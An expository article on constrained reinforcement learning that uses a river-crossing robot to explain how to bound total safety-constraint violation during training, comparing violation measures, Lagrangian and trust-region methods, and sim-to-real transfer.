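# Bounding total constraint violation while an agent learns in a real environment

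## Learning by trial and error under a safety limit

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns a task by trying actions and repeating those that earn more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning also measures a cost, such as damage, heat or danger, and the agent should do the task as well as it can while keeping that cost within a set limit. The usual aim is for the agent to respect the limit once it has finished learning. But learning takes thousands of attempts, and on a real machine every bad attempt does harm. Some researchers therefore try to bound the total cost over all of training, as well as the cost of the trained agent's behavior.

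### A river and a three-minute limit

A robot has to cross a river to reach a casualty on the far bank. At each one-minute step, the robot is in some state (its position, the water depth and the minutes elapsed) and chooses an action, here a move in one of four directions. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, which may involve chance. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the robot reaches the casualty or after 60 steps; then the team carries it back to the start. Arriving at minute *t* earns a reward of 60 − *t*, and not arriving earns nothing. Each minute in the water incurs a cost of 1. The cost limit is 3, so a policy may keep the robot in the water for at most three minutes per episode on average.

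Researchers write such a task as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, a model that Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to Eitan Altman's work of 1999. "Markov" means that the odds of each next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Let R(π) be the expected total reward of an episode under a policy π, and C(π) its expected total cost. The problem is then:

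maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

with d = 3 for the river. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. Many papers also discount, which means that they count later steps for a little less than earlier ones; in a 60-minute episode a plain sum will do.

Suppose the robot has three sensible things it could do, with these averages:

| Policy | Arrival | Expected reward | Expected cost | Limit minus cost |
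|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay on the near bank | never | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Walk upstream to a ford | minute 36 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| Wade straight across | minute 12 | 48 | 5 | −2 |

Wading straight across earns the most reward but breaks the limit. Crossing at the ford stays within the limit, but the robot can do better by choosing at random between the two. If it heads for the ford with probability 2/3 and straight across with probability 1/3, its expected cost is exactly 3 and its expected reward is 32. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy in a CMDP may have to be random. Because the limit applies only to expected cost, a policy can count as safe even if it puts the robot in the water for five minutes in one episode out of three. Wachi, Shen and Sui review seven common definitions of safety in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations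 in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Some are stricter and require the limit to hold in every episode or at every step, but a limit on expected cost is among the most popular.

The last column of the table gives the safety margin, which is how far a policy's expected cost lies below the limit. The margin matters most for a policy the team knows to be safe before training starts, because it is the room the robot has for experiments. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes the margin of the known policy from the largest margin any policy could reach. On the river, the largest margin is 3, which the robot attains by staying on the bank. If the ford were the only policy the team knew to be safe, and the team knew only that it takes "at most two and a half minutes", the starting margin would be one half.

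### Why the robot breaks the limit while it learns

If the robot had a chart of the currents and knew the odds of every slip, it would not need trial and error. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that linear programming can directly find the best policy for a small CMDP whose workings are known. The learning robot doesn't have this information. In the setting of Zuo and Stradi, which is typical, the learner sees the rewards and costs only of the steps it takes, so the robot has to make a crossing to find out how long it lasts.

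One crossing can't show whether a route is safe either, because C(π) is an average. If wading straight across takes two minutes on a calm day and eight on a rough one, a first try on a calm day makes an unsafe route look safe. Efroni and colleagues explain that, in general, the limit applies to the agent's performance over a whole episode in a world it does not know, so the agent can only estimate whether a policy complies, and it may break the limit many times while the estimate improves.

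An agent is likely to violate the constraint most in its first episodes, because it has not yet learned what to do. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random at the start of training, with people working nearby. A river robot that picks directions at random may wade in and out for much of the hour. In the worst case, it spends all 60 minutes in the water, twenty times the limit.

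Caution alone is not enough, because an agent can stay within a safety limit without accomplishing its task. In *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024) built a small grid world, RiverGrid, in which the goal lay behind five river tiles. The limit allowed exactly five steps in the water, so walking straight ahead was both permitted and best. They ran two standard constrained learning algorithms on it, and both produced an agent that stayed within the limit by never leaving its starting tile.

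To measure what such caution loses, the field uses regret: the reward lost during learning compared with always using the best policy that respects the limits. If π* is that best policy and πₖ the policy in episode k, then

regret after K episodes = sum over k = 1, …, K of [R(π*) − R(πₖ)].

On the river, R(π*) is 32. A hundred episodes on the bank add 3,200 to the regret, and a hundred trips by the ford add 800. An algorithm counts as learning, in this sense, when its regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, because the average regret per episode then shrinks towards zero. Efroni and colleagues note that a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than π*. Each episode of wading straight across lowers the regret by 16, so a regret figure means little without a figure for violations.

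### A price on cost, or small checked steps

One way to discourage the robot from wading is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for every minute it is wet. With the numbers above, the robot does best by wading straight across if the penalty is below 8, by using the ford if it is between 8 and 12, and by staying on the bank if it is above 12. A designer would need to know the river to work out these thresholds before training. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object to fixed penalties in general because nobody can check in advance which penalty corresponds to the safety level they want. They add that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not enforce the limit during training.

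Primal-dual methods, also known as Lagrangian methods, let the fine adjust itself. They alternate between improving the policy at the current price of cost, λ, and correcting the price:

new λ = λ + α (C(π) − d), but never below zero

where α sets the size of the correction. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. OpenAI describes the change from the designer's side: instead of fixing the fine for each collision of a self-driving car, one fixes the acceptable collision rate and lets the fine move until the car meets it. For the river, start at λ = 0 with α = 1.5, and suppose that the robot always finds the best of its three policies at the current price. It wades straight across in the first three rounds, while the price climbs from 0 to 3, 6 and then 9. At 9 it switches to the ford, the price drops to 7.5, and it wades straight across again. From then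 on it repeats a cycle of one direct crossing and two trips by the ford. The average cost over the cycle is exactly 3, so the method has found the right mixture, but it got there through three rounds in a row at five minutes each and it goes back over the limit in every cycle.

Training is harder in practice, because the robot needs many episodes to improve its policy at each penalty weight, and its measurements of violations are noisy. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the update rule itself. The weight is a running sum of past violations, so it responds late, overshoots and swings back. Their rule, which borrows from control engineering, lowered the rate of violations by up to 74% compared with older rules on simulated benchmarks, but this result doesn't bound total violation. Efroni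 and colleagues observe that Lagrangian methods in general may eventually reach the right policy but guarantee nothing about the policies used along the way.

Trust-region methods instead restrict how far the policy may move at once. The agent collects data with its present policy and uses them to predict the reward and cost of slightly different ones. It then takes the most rewarding policy that is close to the present one and has a predicted cost within the limit. The new policy must stay close because the data describe the states that the old policy visits, and the predictions get worse the further the new policy strays from it. Suppose the robot starts on the bank and each update may raise its probability of wading across by at most 0.05. Each update then adds up to a quarter of a minute to the expected cost, and the updates stop at a probability of 0.6, where the cost reaches the limit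 of 3 minutes. If the robot wrongly believes that a crossing takes four minutes, it stops at 0.75 instead, with a true cost of 3.75 minutes. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind in *Constrained Policy Optimization* and proved that an ideal step can exceed the limit only by a bounded amount, which is smaller for smaller steps. The software only approximates that step, though, and Wachi and colleagues list the method as having no safety guarantee during or after training.

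### Training, deployment and the final policy

During training, the policy changes from episode to episode; the agent then does the actual job with the final policy, which is called deployment. All or part of training can take place in a simulator, a computer model of the river in which a wet minute is logged but has no physical consequences. Ray and colleagues credited simulators with most of the successes of reinforcement learning up to 2019, but they expected training to move into the real world for tasks that are hard to simulate, especially those involving people.

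Shperberg and colleagues set separate limits for training and deployment. Their example is rescue workers who practise in warmer water than they will later work in. They note that the training limit can be infinite in a simulator. Standard constrained learning uses one limit throughout and tolerates violations during training because, as they describe it, its main objective is to reach a compliant policy quickly.

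The usual tests reflect that objective. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, found that many benchmarks compare algorithms only by the reward and cost of the final policy. Two river robots that both finish with the best policy, at a reward of 32 and a cost of 3, would tie on these measures even if one spent five minutes in the water in each of its first 200 episodes and the other spent fifty, for totals of 1,000 and 10,000 minutes. Ray and colleagues recommended a third measure, the average cost over all of training, which would distinguish the two robots.

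Guarantees cover training even less often than tests do. Wachi and colleagues list 18 methods that learn by interaction under a limit on expected cost. Twelve have no safety guarantee, five have one that applies only after the method has converged, and one has a guarantee that covers training. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that keeping the intermediate policies within the limit is much harder than getting the final policy within it, and usually requires an extra assumption, such as a safe policy to start from.

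## Why violations during training count outside a simulator

### Rescue workers in cold water

In Shperberg and colleagues' example, rescue workers on a real call can endure at most three minutes in frigid water before succumbing to hypothermia, but they can endure fifteen in the warmer training water. Trainers can therefore let beginners take up to fifteen minutes over a rescue, provided everyone can do it in three by the end of the course. Shperberg and colleagues add that when training takes place in a real environment, it can be important to bound the time workers spend in the water throughout training. A per-session limit doesn't do this, because a worker who spends fifteen minutes in the water in each of 200 sessions never breaks the limit but spends 50 hours in the water overall.

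The example concerns human trainees and applies to robots only by analogy; the paper's own experiments all take place in simulation. The example's three-minute figure also doesn't fit the medical evidence. According to Tipton, Collier and colleagues, in *Cold Water Immersion*, adults are not at risk of hypothermia for at least 30 minutes, even in ice-cold water. The first three minutes are dangerous because of cold shock, in which sudden chilling of the skin makes people gasp and breathe uncontrollably fast, and they can inhale enough water to drown. After that, the muscles and nerves near the surface cool, and even good swimmers can lose the ability to swim in as little as ten minutes, according to *The experience of drowning*. A three-minute limit is therefore much too short for hypothermia and too long to protect anyone from cold shock. The wrong number doesn't undermine the case for capping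 total time, but that case does depend on how harm builds up over time.

### The argument for a cap

The case for bounding the total rests on four premises:

1. A violation in the real environment does harm when it happens.
2. A safe final policy does not undo that harm.
3. The harm grows with the total.
4. The agent has to do some of its learning in the real environment.

If all four hold, limiting the harm requires limiting the total violation during training, however well the agent behaves afterward.

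The first two premises are hard to dispute. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, give the example of a real robot arm that hits fragile objects or bystanders while it learns. The harm need not be physical. Ray and colleagues also mention systems that answer questions about medical emergencies. Correct answers to later patients do not help a patient who got a false one early in training.

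Many real systems have no separate training phase in which an agent can make mistakes. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, point out that an agent learning on such a system has to behave reasonably and safely almost at once, because its exploratory actions usually have consequences. There is often only one copy of the system, so researchers can't spread the trial and error over hundreds of machines as they do in simulation.

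Whether harm grows with the total, and whether the agent really has to learn in the real environment, are less obvious.

### Harm that adds up, heals or is final

Wear is the simplest case. If every minute in the water grinds the same amount of grit into the river robot's joints, the damage depends only on the number of minutes:

wear = a × (total minutes in the water)

where *a* is the wear per minute. Suppose the joints last for 1,000 wet minutes. The team can then cap the total at 1,000 and needn't care whether the robot takes them in short dips or long ones, early in training or late. A robot that spent 10,000 minutes in the water would need ten sets of joints, even if it ended up with the same final policy. Radiation protection works in a similar way. Regulators cap a worker's dose over the year, on the assumption that every extra unit adds the same small risk of cancer.

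Cold does not work like this, because people warm up again. Compare fifteen one-minute dips, with time to recover after each, with a single immersion of fifteen minutes. The total is the same. But if a swimmer's muscles begin to fail after ten minutes, a better measure of the harm is

harm = sum over all dips of max(0, minutes in the dip − 10)

which gives 0 for the fifteen short dips and 5 for the long immersion. A cap on total minutes would treat the two training plans as equally dangerous.

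This formula leaves out cold shock, and including it would make the comparison less one-sided. *Mechanisms of drowning in children* reports that cold shock lasts two to three minutes and peaks after about 30 seconds. A worker who takes fifteen short dips goes through that peak up to fifteen times, while one who stays in goes through it once. The risks of repeated dips don't simply add up, because the body gets used to the cold. Medical Xpress (2019) reports that six three-minute dips can halve the shock, so eighteen minutes in the water can leave the worker safer than before.

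Eckel and colleagues proposed a measure for this kind of problem, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps. It takes the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode and averages it over episodes. If each step lasts a minute, the river robot scores 1 when it enters the water fifteen times in an episode for a minute each, and 15 when it stays in for fifteen minutes. The usual measure, the episode's cost, is 15 in both cases. They applied the new measure during training to algorithms that learn only from the current policy's data and to others that reuse old data. They also built a small, fast test task so that designers can check a new algorithm without a long training run.

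The measure accounts for recovery only roughly, because a single safe step resets the count. Someone who spends ten minutes in the water, one minute on the bank and another ten minutes in the water scores 10, although one minute is too short to warm up. A designer who knew how fast the body cools and recovers could include its temperature in the state and charge a cost only while the temperature is dangerously low. The total would then be meaningful again, because it would count time in danger instead of time in the water. But the designer may not know those rates for a new robot in a new place.

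Some harm is permanent. If the current sweeps the robot away, training ends, even if the robot has used only 40 of its 1,000 allowed wet minutes. A cap on wet minutes reduces this risk. If each minute carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the robot, a cap of 100 minutes keeps the total chance of loss below 10%. But the team has to know those odds to choose the cap, and a minute in a flood is riskier than a minute at the ford. The team could instead count losing the robot as one violation and not count wet minutes. Because the robot can be lost only once, the expected total would then be the probability of losing it, and the bound would have to be far below one. A bound of 0.01 would allow at most a 1% chance of loss.

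Other researchers try to prevent irreversible harm by forbidding the agent to enter any state from which it cannot return. Ray and colleagues think this is a useful rule of thumb for some robots but a poor definition of safety, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. For example, it would forbid cutting a jammed seat belt to rescue someone.

A plain sum of violations is the right measure only for harm like wear, where every unit does the same damage and nothing heals. The original example of trainees in cold water fits slightly awkwardly, because they recover between sessions and even adapt. A robot's joints don't recover or adapt, so the case for capping the total is stronger for the robot than for the trainees.

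### Could the agent learn somewhere else?

To keep its mistakes from doing harm, the agent could learn from recordings of past operation or in a simulator.

Learning from recordings causes no new violations, but recordings cover only what somebody has already done. If the river team has always used the ford, its records contain nothing about wading straight across. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the logs of a real system may hold far less data, and cover far fewer situations, than learning algorithms are designed for. Data remain a bottleneck. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) observes that good robot data costs orders of magnitude more to collect than text, and that robotics has no source of data comparable to the internet.

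The stronger alternative is to train in a simulator, where the agent can try anything, but a simulator never quite matches the real world. The usual remedy is domain randomization, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator with slightly different physics so that it doesn't rely on the details of any one. To respect a cost limit, the agent keeps its average cost across all the versions within that limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can fail. Suppose the limit is an average of three minutes per crossing, and the robot takes two minutes in one simulated river, three in another and four in a third. The policy passes because the average is three. If the real river is like the slowest of these, the robot exceeds the limit on an average trip, and the real river may be worse than any of them.

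Their remedy starts from a bound that they prove:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + allowance for mismatch

The allowance depends on how far the simulators are from reality in the situations that the policy gets into. Nobody can calculate it without data from the real system, so the method estimates it from the simulators alone. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict what will happen next, and the method measures how much their predictions vary. It then adds this disagreement to the cost:

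charged cost = cost + λ × disagreement

where λ sets the degree of caution. A policy now has to keep the charged cost within the limit. On the river, the robot would learn to avoid fast water, where a small error about the current makes a large difference to where it ends up.

The team trained policies for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, entirely in simulation, then ran five trials on the car and ten on the robot. The SPiDR policies stayed within the cost limit on both machines. Policies from ordinary domain randomization met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the real hardware. The four-legged robot lost about as much reward in the move from simulation to reality with SPiDR as without it. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward because the less cautious policies tended to overshoot the target.

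These robots did no learning in the real world, so they violated no real constraints while learning. The fourth premise therefore fails for tasks with a good enough simulator, because training causes no real violations to bound.

But comparing simulators does not reveal an error they all share. *Into My Arms* (2026), on a robot that moves people and objects, describes such an error. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help with placement. The same push would have tipped over a real wheelchair. The developers noticed the problem and enlarged the chair's outline in the simulator, so that the robot kept clear of the real one. Varying the physics would not have exposed the error, because the chair would have stayed fixed in every version. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns more generally that a policy can succeed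 at its task on the real machine and still depend on a safety assumption that was true only in the simulator.

SPiDR's guarantee therefore assumes that the mismatch has a bound, and disagreement between the simulated versions works best as a warning when reality is close to them. It can still account for some effects the simulator omits. In one test, the researchers trained on a simple race-car simulator and evaluated on another that included physics the first lacked, and SPiDR was the only one of four methods to stay within the limit. If the simulators disagree so much that no policy meets the stricter limit, As and colleagues see only two options, improving the simulator or learning safely on the real system.

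Other recent work also continues to adapt policies after simulation. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains a policy under many simulated conditions, then adjusts how much risk it takes during real-world operation. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* argues that without learning on the real robot, performance is limited by the quality of the simulator and data. It also finds that simply continuing to train a simulated policy on the real robot can make the policy forget what it learned. A robot that learned safe habits in simulation could lose them during this further training and start breaking limits again with people nearby.

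Simulation therefore weakens the fourth premise, because the early part of training, when an agent is likely to do the most damage, can happen in the simulator. Total violation in the real environment still matters wherever the simulator is poor, the surroundings change or the robot has to improve while it works, but it should be much smaller than it would be for a robot that started without any training.

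### What strict limits do to learning

A cap on violations can also limit how much an agent learns. On RiverGrid, the two standard algorithms that never left their starting tile had been trained under the strict limit from the beginning. All of the reward lies across the water, so an agent that takes a few random steps into the river and turns back violates the constraint and gets no reward. It may learn to stay out of the water before it ever reaches the far bank.

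Violations can also give the agent information it can't get any other way. Liu and colleagues study an agent that hasn't been told where the danger lies and gets a signal only after it breaks a constraint. The agent uses its experience to build a model of its surroundings and a classifier that labels situations as safe or unsafe. Having too few unsafe examples is a problem because if 99 situations out of 100 are safe, a classifier that calls everything safe is right 99% of the time. The researchers therefore store safe and unsafe examples separately and limit the ratio between them in training.

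To learn as much as it can from its few violations, the agent considers many plans, predicts each one's outcome with several models, and judges the plan by the worst predicted cost at each step. In the simulated Safety Gym tasks, it learned with far fewer violations than Constrained Policy Optimization or a Lagrangian method. This supports allowing a few violations rather than banning them outright, at least where the agent has to discover the danger for itself and no single violation is catastrophic.

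A larger allowance for violations can lead to a better final policy. Shperberg and colleagues found that agents earned more reward at deployment if their limits were loose early in training and tightened later, although the agents behaved less safely during training. In real water, the trainers would have to decide how many more hours of exposure to accept for a better rescue technique.

*SLowRL* (2026) reports the opposite for walking robots that keep learning on real hardware after training in simulation. Safety constraints made their learning more efficient. The robot had no failures during training, whereas full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the policy's parameters, led to frequent falls. Falls interrupt learning on a real machine because someone has to pick the robot up and check it for damage before it can continue.

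The two results are compatible because only the walking robot started with a working policy, which it just needed to adjust. The RiverGrid agent started untrained and had to wander into the water to discover that crossing was worthwhile. A strict limit is likely to hinder a beginner much more than a robot that can already walk, which is another reason to make the early mistakes in a simulator, even an imperfect one.

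## What is being added up: total cost, excess and cancellation

A team that wants to bound the river robot's total violation has to decide what to add up. Suppose the robot trains for five episodes under a limit of 3 minutes per episode, using policies with expected costs of 2, 5, 1, 6 and 1 minutes. The total is 15, 5, 3 or 0, depending on the measure.

### Six measures of one training run

Most of the measures use an episode's excess, which is how far its expected cost lies above the limit:

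eₖ = C(πₖ) − d

The five excesses here are −1, 2, −2, 3 and −2.

| Measure | Formula | This run |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | sum of C(πₖ) | 15 |
| Terminal violation | max(0, sum of eₖ) | 0 |
| Budget violation | largest sum of eₖ over consecutive episodes, or 0 if no such sum is positive | 3 |
| Hard violation | sum of max(0, eₖ) | 5 |
| Over-limit episodes | number of episodes with eₖ > 0 | 2 |
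| Worst episode | largest C(πₖ) | 6 |

For the moment, treat each episode's expected minutes as the minutes it actually took.

If the team is worried about wear on the robot's joints, it needs the total cost, because the joints last for 1,000 wet minutes whatever the limit is. Total cost equals K × d plus the sum of the excesses, so it can be high even when every episode stays within the limit. A robot that spends exactly 3 minutes in the wet in every episode has no terminal, budget or hard violation, but it wears out three sets of joints over 1,000 episodes.

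Terminal violation compares the whole run with the whole allowance. Five episodes at three minutes each allow 15 minutes, and the robot used 15. This comparison is right if, for example, a maintenance contract covers an average of three wet minutes per trip and the two sides settle the bill at the end.

Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values*, explains budget violation, a less familiar measure, as the size of the reserve that overspending requires. If the robot carried a drying pack that soaked up water on trips over the limit and dried out on trips under it, the reserve would be the pack's capacity. The amount of water in the pack is a running total of the excesses, reset to zero whenever it goes negative because a dry pack can't get any drier. For the five episodes this total is 0, 2, 0, 3 and 1, so the pack must hold 3. Checking the terminal violation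 after every episode would never give more than 2, because it would credit the robot for the minute it saved in the first episode, when the pack was already dry. The order of the episodes also matters, since the pack would have had to hold 5 if the robot had made its three short trips first.

Hard violation suits damage that a later safe trip doesn't repair, such as when water gets past the seals after three minutes and ruins more of the electronics every minute after that. The number of over-limit episodes matters if someone has to take the robot apart and inspect it after each one. The worst episode shows whether a housing rated for five minutes would have survived.

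Terminal violation is never larger than budget violation, because the whole run is one stretch of consecutive episodes. Budget violation is never larger than hard violation, because leaving out the negative excesses can only raise a sum. The gaps can be large. Aggarwal gives the example of excesses that alternate between −1 and +1. Over 1,000 episodes, the terminal violation is 0, the budget violation is 1 and the hard violation is 500.

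Papers are easy to miscompare because they use the same name for different quantities. "Cumulative constraint violation" means terminal violation in Aggarwal's paper, hard violation in several of the papers it cites, and total cost (the sum of expected costs) in the paper by Shperberg and colleagues. Under the last meaning, a robot that takes two minutes in every episode accumulates violations without ever breaking the limit. For the five episodes above, the three meanings give 0, 5 and 15.

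### When safe episodes cancel unsafe ones

The sum of the excesses can be zero because every episode met the limit exactly, or because dangerous episodes and overcautious ones balanced out. Efroni and colleagues drew this distinction for CMDPs in 2020 and called the balancing "error cancellations". They defined one total that adds the signed excesses and another that adds only the positive ones. A bound on the positive sum is also a bound on the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold. They bounded the positive sum for algorithms that solve a linear program in each episode. For their Lagrangian algorithms they could bound only the signed sum, and they suspected that this was a limitation of the algorithms rather than the proofs.

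Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, argue against letting overcautious episodes cancel out violations. With cancellation, a learner that breaks the limit in every second episode and is overcautious in between can have a total violation of zero. They give the example of a car or drone that has to stay on a track. If it crashes into a wall, being too careful in the next episode doesn't help. They attribute the problem to primal-dual methods, whose policies swing back and forth around the best one, so the average settles down while the individual policies do not. In their tests on simple simulated tasks, the standard algorithms failed to make hard violation, which doesn't allow cancellation, grow more slowly than the number of training episodes. They concluded that cancellation is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

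The self-adjusting penalty on cost does this in the river example. Each cycle of one direct crossing and two trips by the ford has excesses of 2, −1 and −1 minutes. If each trip is one episode, 300 cycles add nothing to the signed sum and 600 minutes to the hard violation.

Suppose a second robot uses the river's best policy, wading straight across with probability 1/3 on every trip. Its expected cost is always 3, so its hard violation is zero. Over 900 trips it still wades straight across about 300 times, and its joints wear as much as the first robot's. The practical difference is that the second robot has a single policy the team can deploy. If the first robot's training stops on a direct crossing, the team is left with a policy that averages five minutes. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) similarly object in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained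 Markov Decision Processes* that a method which is right only on average does not directly yield a policy that is both safe and best.

The 2023 paper also converts hard violation into a number of episodes. Every episode that goes over the limit by at least ε adds at least ε to the sum, so

number of episodes over by ε or more ≤ hard violation / ε.

A hard violation of 600 minutes therefore allows at most 300 episodes that are two or more minutes over the limit. It does not usefully bound the number of slight violations, because 1,000 episodes at 3.001 minutes add up to a hard violation of only one minute.

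The case against cancellation is convincing for crashes but not for every kind of harm. With joint wear, a minute saved on one trip makes up for an extra minute on another, so a team that cares only about wear should want safe episodes to offset unsafe ones.

### Expected minutes and actual minutes

All the figures so far are averages, which can hide long trips. A policy might keep the robot in the water for one minute two times in three and for seven minutes one time in three. Its average is (1 + 1 + 7)/3 = 3 minutes, so it counts as no violation.

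Adding up only the amounts by which the realised cost exceeds the limit would not show whether the robot is learning, because even the best policy would keep accumulating violation. The realised cost is the number of minutes that the robot actually spent in the water. Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, explain why they don't use this measure for multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of options and there are no states to keep track of. Even a learner that used the best strategy in every round would accumulate violation in proportion to the number of rounds, because the unlucky rounds would count and the lucky ones could not offset them. On the river, the best policy wades straight across on every third trip, at five minutes each time, and would accumulate about 667 minutes of realised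 violation in 1,000 episodes.

If the long trips cause the damage, the team can change the cost to count only the minutes after the first three of each trip, provided that the state includes how long the robot has already been in the water. The policy with one-minute and seven-minute trips then has an expected cost of 4/3 per episode, so it violates any limit below 4/3.

Totals are easier to convert, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Let Zₖ be the realised minutes in episode k, and let Dₖ = Zₖ − C(πₖ) be the part due to luck. The agent chooses πₖ before the episode starts, so Dₖ averages zero whatever happened earlier. If an episode lasts at most 60 minutes, Zₖ lies between 0 and 60, so Dₖ always lies in an interval 60 wide. For any positive number s, Markov's inequality gives

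P(sum of Dₖ ≥ t) ≤ e^(−st) × E[e^(s × sum of Dₖ)].

Hoeffding's lemma covers a single episode: if a quantity averages zero and lies in an interval of width 60, the average of e^(sD) is at most e^(s² × 60²/8). Applying the lemma to the last episode, then the one before it, and so on back to the first turns the right-hand side into

exp(−st + K × s² × 60²/8).

This is smallest at s = 4t/(K × 60²), which leaves

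P(sum of Dₖ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(K × 60²)).

This is the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality. The ends of the interval shift as the policy changes, but its width stays the same, and *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) points out that the inequality still holds in that case.

Setting the right-hand side to 0.01 gives t = 60 × √(K × ln(100)/2). For 1,000 episodes that is about 2,880 minutes. So the realised total exceeds the expected total by more than about 2,880 minutes with a probability of at most 1%. With probability at least 99%, then,

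realised total ≤ K × d + terminal violation + 2,880.

If the terminal violation is zero, the team can be sure only that the total is less than 5,880 minutes, nearly double the 3,000 it expects. Hard violation can replace terminal violation in this formula, but it is at least as large, so it never gives a tighter bound on the total.

The allowance of 2,880 minutes is large because the calculation allows for trips of up to an hour. If the team pulls the robot out after ten minutes in the water, the allowance drops to 480 minutes. The allowance grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so over 100,000 episodes, with hour-long trips still possible, it is about 28,800 minutes on top of an expected 300,000.

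### Limits on a minute, an episode or the whole of training

The seven definitions of safety that Wachi and colleagues review all restrict what a single policy may do. None limits the sum over training. Writing cₕ for the cost at minute h and B for the most the team will accept over all of training, one can add that case as a third row:

| Limit applies to | On average | With certainty |
|---|---|---|
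| Each minute | E[cₕ] ≤ limit | cₕ ≤ limit |
| Each episode | E[sum of cₕ] ≤ d | sum of cₕ ≤ d |
| All of training | sum of C(πₖ) ≤ B | sum of Zₖ ≤ B |

Each minute in the river has a cost of 1, so a limit of 0.05 that must always hold for every minute keeps the robot out of the river. If the limit applies only to the average cost of each minute, the robot can have a 5% chance of being in the water at any given minute, which adds up to an average of three minutes per hour. A limit of 3 on each of five episodes keeps the total to at most 15, but a limit of 15 on the total alone would let the robot spend all 15 minutes in the water in one episode.

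Another of the seven definitions limits the probability that the robot enters an unsafe state at any point in an episode. Wachi and colleagues note that this probability is hard to work with directly, so some researchers replace it with the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability. The same reasoning applies to the whole of training. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each minute in deep water. If its expected total cost over all episodes is at most 0.05, it has at most a 5% chance of ever entering deep water during training.

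The excess also depends on which limit the team subtracts, since Shperberg and colleagues allow a looser one in training than in deployment. Suppose the robot may average five minutes while it trains and three afterward. The five-episode run then has a hard violation of 1 against the training limit and 5 against the deployment limit. The total cost is 15 either way, and it is the figure that matches the researchers' concern about the time rescue workers spend in the water.

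### What a robot can control with noisy readings

Aggarwal studies which measures of violation a learner can keep small when its cost readings are noisy and the constraint may change from round to round, even adversarially.

This problem is simpler than a CMDP because it has no states. Each day the robot picks a number from 0, for staying dry, to 1, for the boldest crossing. It then gets a noisy reading of how far it was above or below that day's limit, along with noisy readings of how the reward and the excess would change if it changed the number slightly. The errors average zero and have bounded variance. Regret compares the robot's choices with the best fixed number that would have respected the limit every day.

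Over K rounds, the expected regret of Aggarwal's algorithm, LEDGER, grows no faster than √K, and its expected budget violation grows no faster than √(K log K). LEDGER keeps a running balance of measured overspending and resets it to zero whenever it goes negative. As the balance rises, LEDGER gives exponentially more weight to the limit, relative to the reward, when it next turns the dial. It also clips extreme readings so that a single large error can't dominate the balance. It doesn't need a safety margin, so it works even when the best the robot can do is meet the limit exactly.

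These rates describe growth over long runs, and the bound for a short run can exceed the worst possible total. If the excess is at most 1 per round and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, Aggarwal's formula gives a bound of about 11,300 for 10,000 rounds, but the total excess can't be more than 10,000. For a million rounds, which few physical robots will reach in training, the bound is about 130,000, or 13% of the worst case.

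Aggarwal proves that no algorithm can remove the logarithm without much larger regret. Suppose the robot could be on either of two rivers whose readings differ only by a tiny constant, where it can safely turn the dial all the way up on the first but breaks the limit with any setting above zero on the second. The smaller the constant, the more days the robot needs to tell the rivers apart through the noise. Until then, it loses reward on the first river if it holds back and breaks the limit on the second if it doesn't. With Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, any algorithm that guarantees regret of order √K has a worst-case violation of at least order √(K log K), even if only the final total counts. An algorithm that reduces the violation to order √K has regret proportional to K.

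Hard violation is much harder to control, partly because noisy readings bias estimates of it. If the robot is exactly at the limit and its readings have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of one minute, the positive part of the measured excess averages 0.4 minutes, although the true excess is zero. A learner that added up the positive readings would therefore count violations that never happened.

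The deeper problem is that two different rivers can produce identical readings. On river A, the excess at setting u is always u − 1/2, but the gauge reads too high or too low by θ, with equal odds, where θ is at most 1/2. On river B, the gauge is exact, but the true excess is u − 1/2 + θ on some days and u − 1/2 − θ on others. On either river, the robot reads u − 1/2 + θ or u − 1/2 − θ.

On river A the best setting is 1/2. If the robot uses that setting on river B, it goes over by θ on half the days, an average of θ/2 per day. If it retreats to 1/2 − θ, it never goes over on river B, but it gives up θ of reward per day on river A. Aggarwal proves that no compromise escapes this:

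regret on A + 2 × hard violation on B ≥ θ × K.

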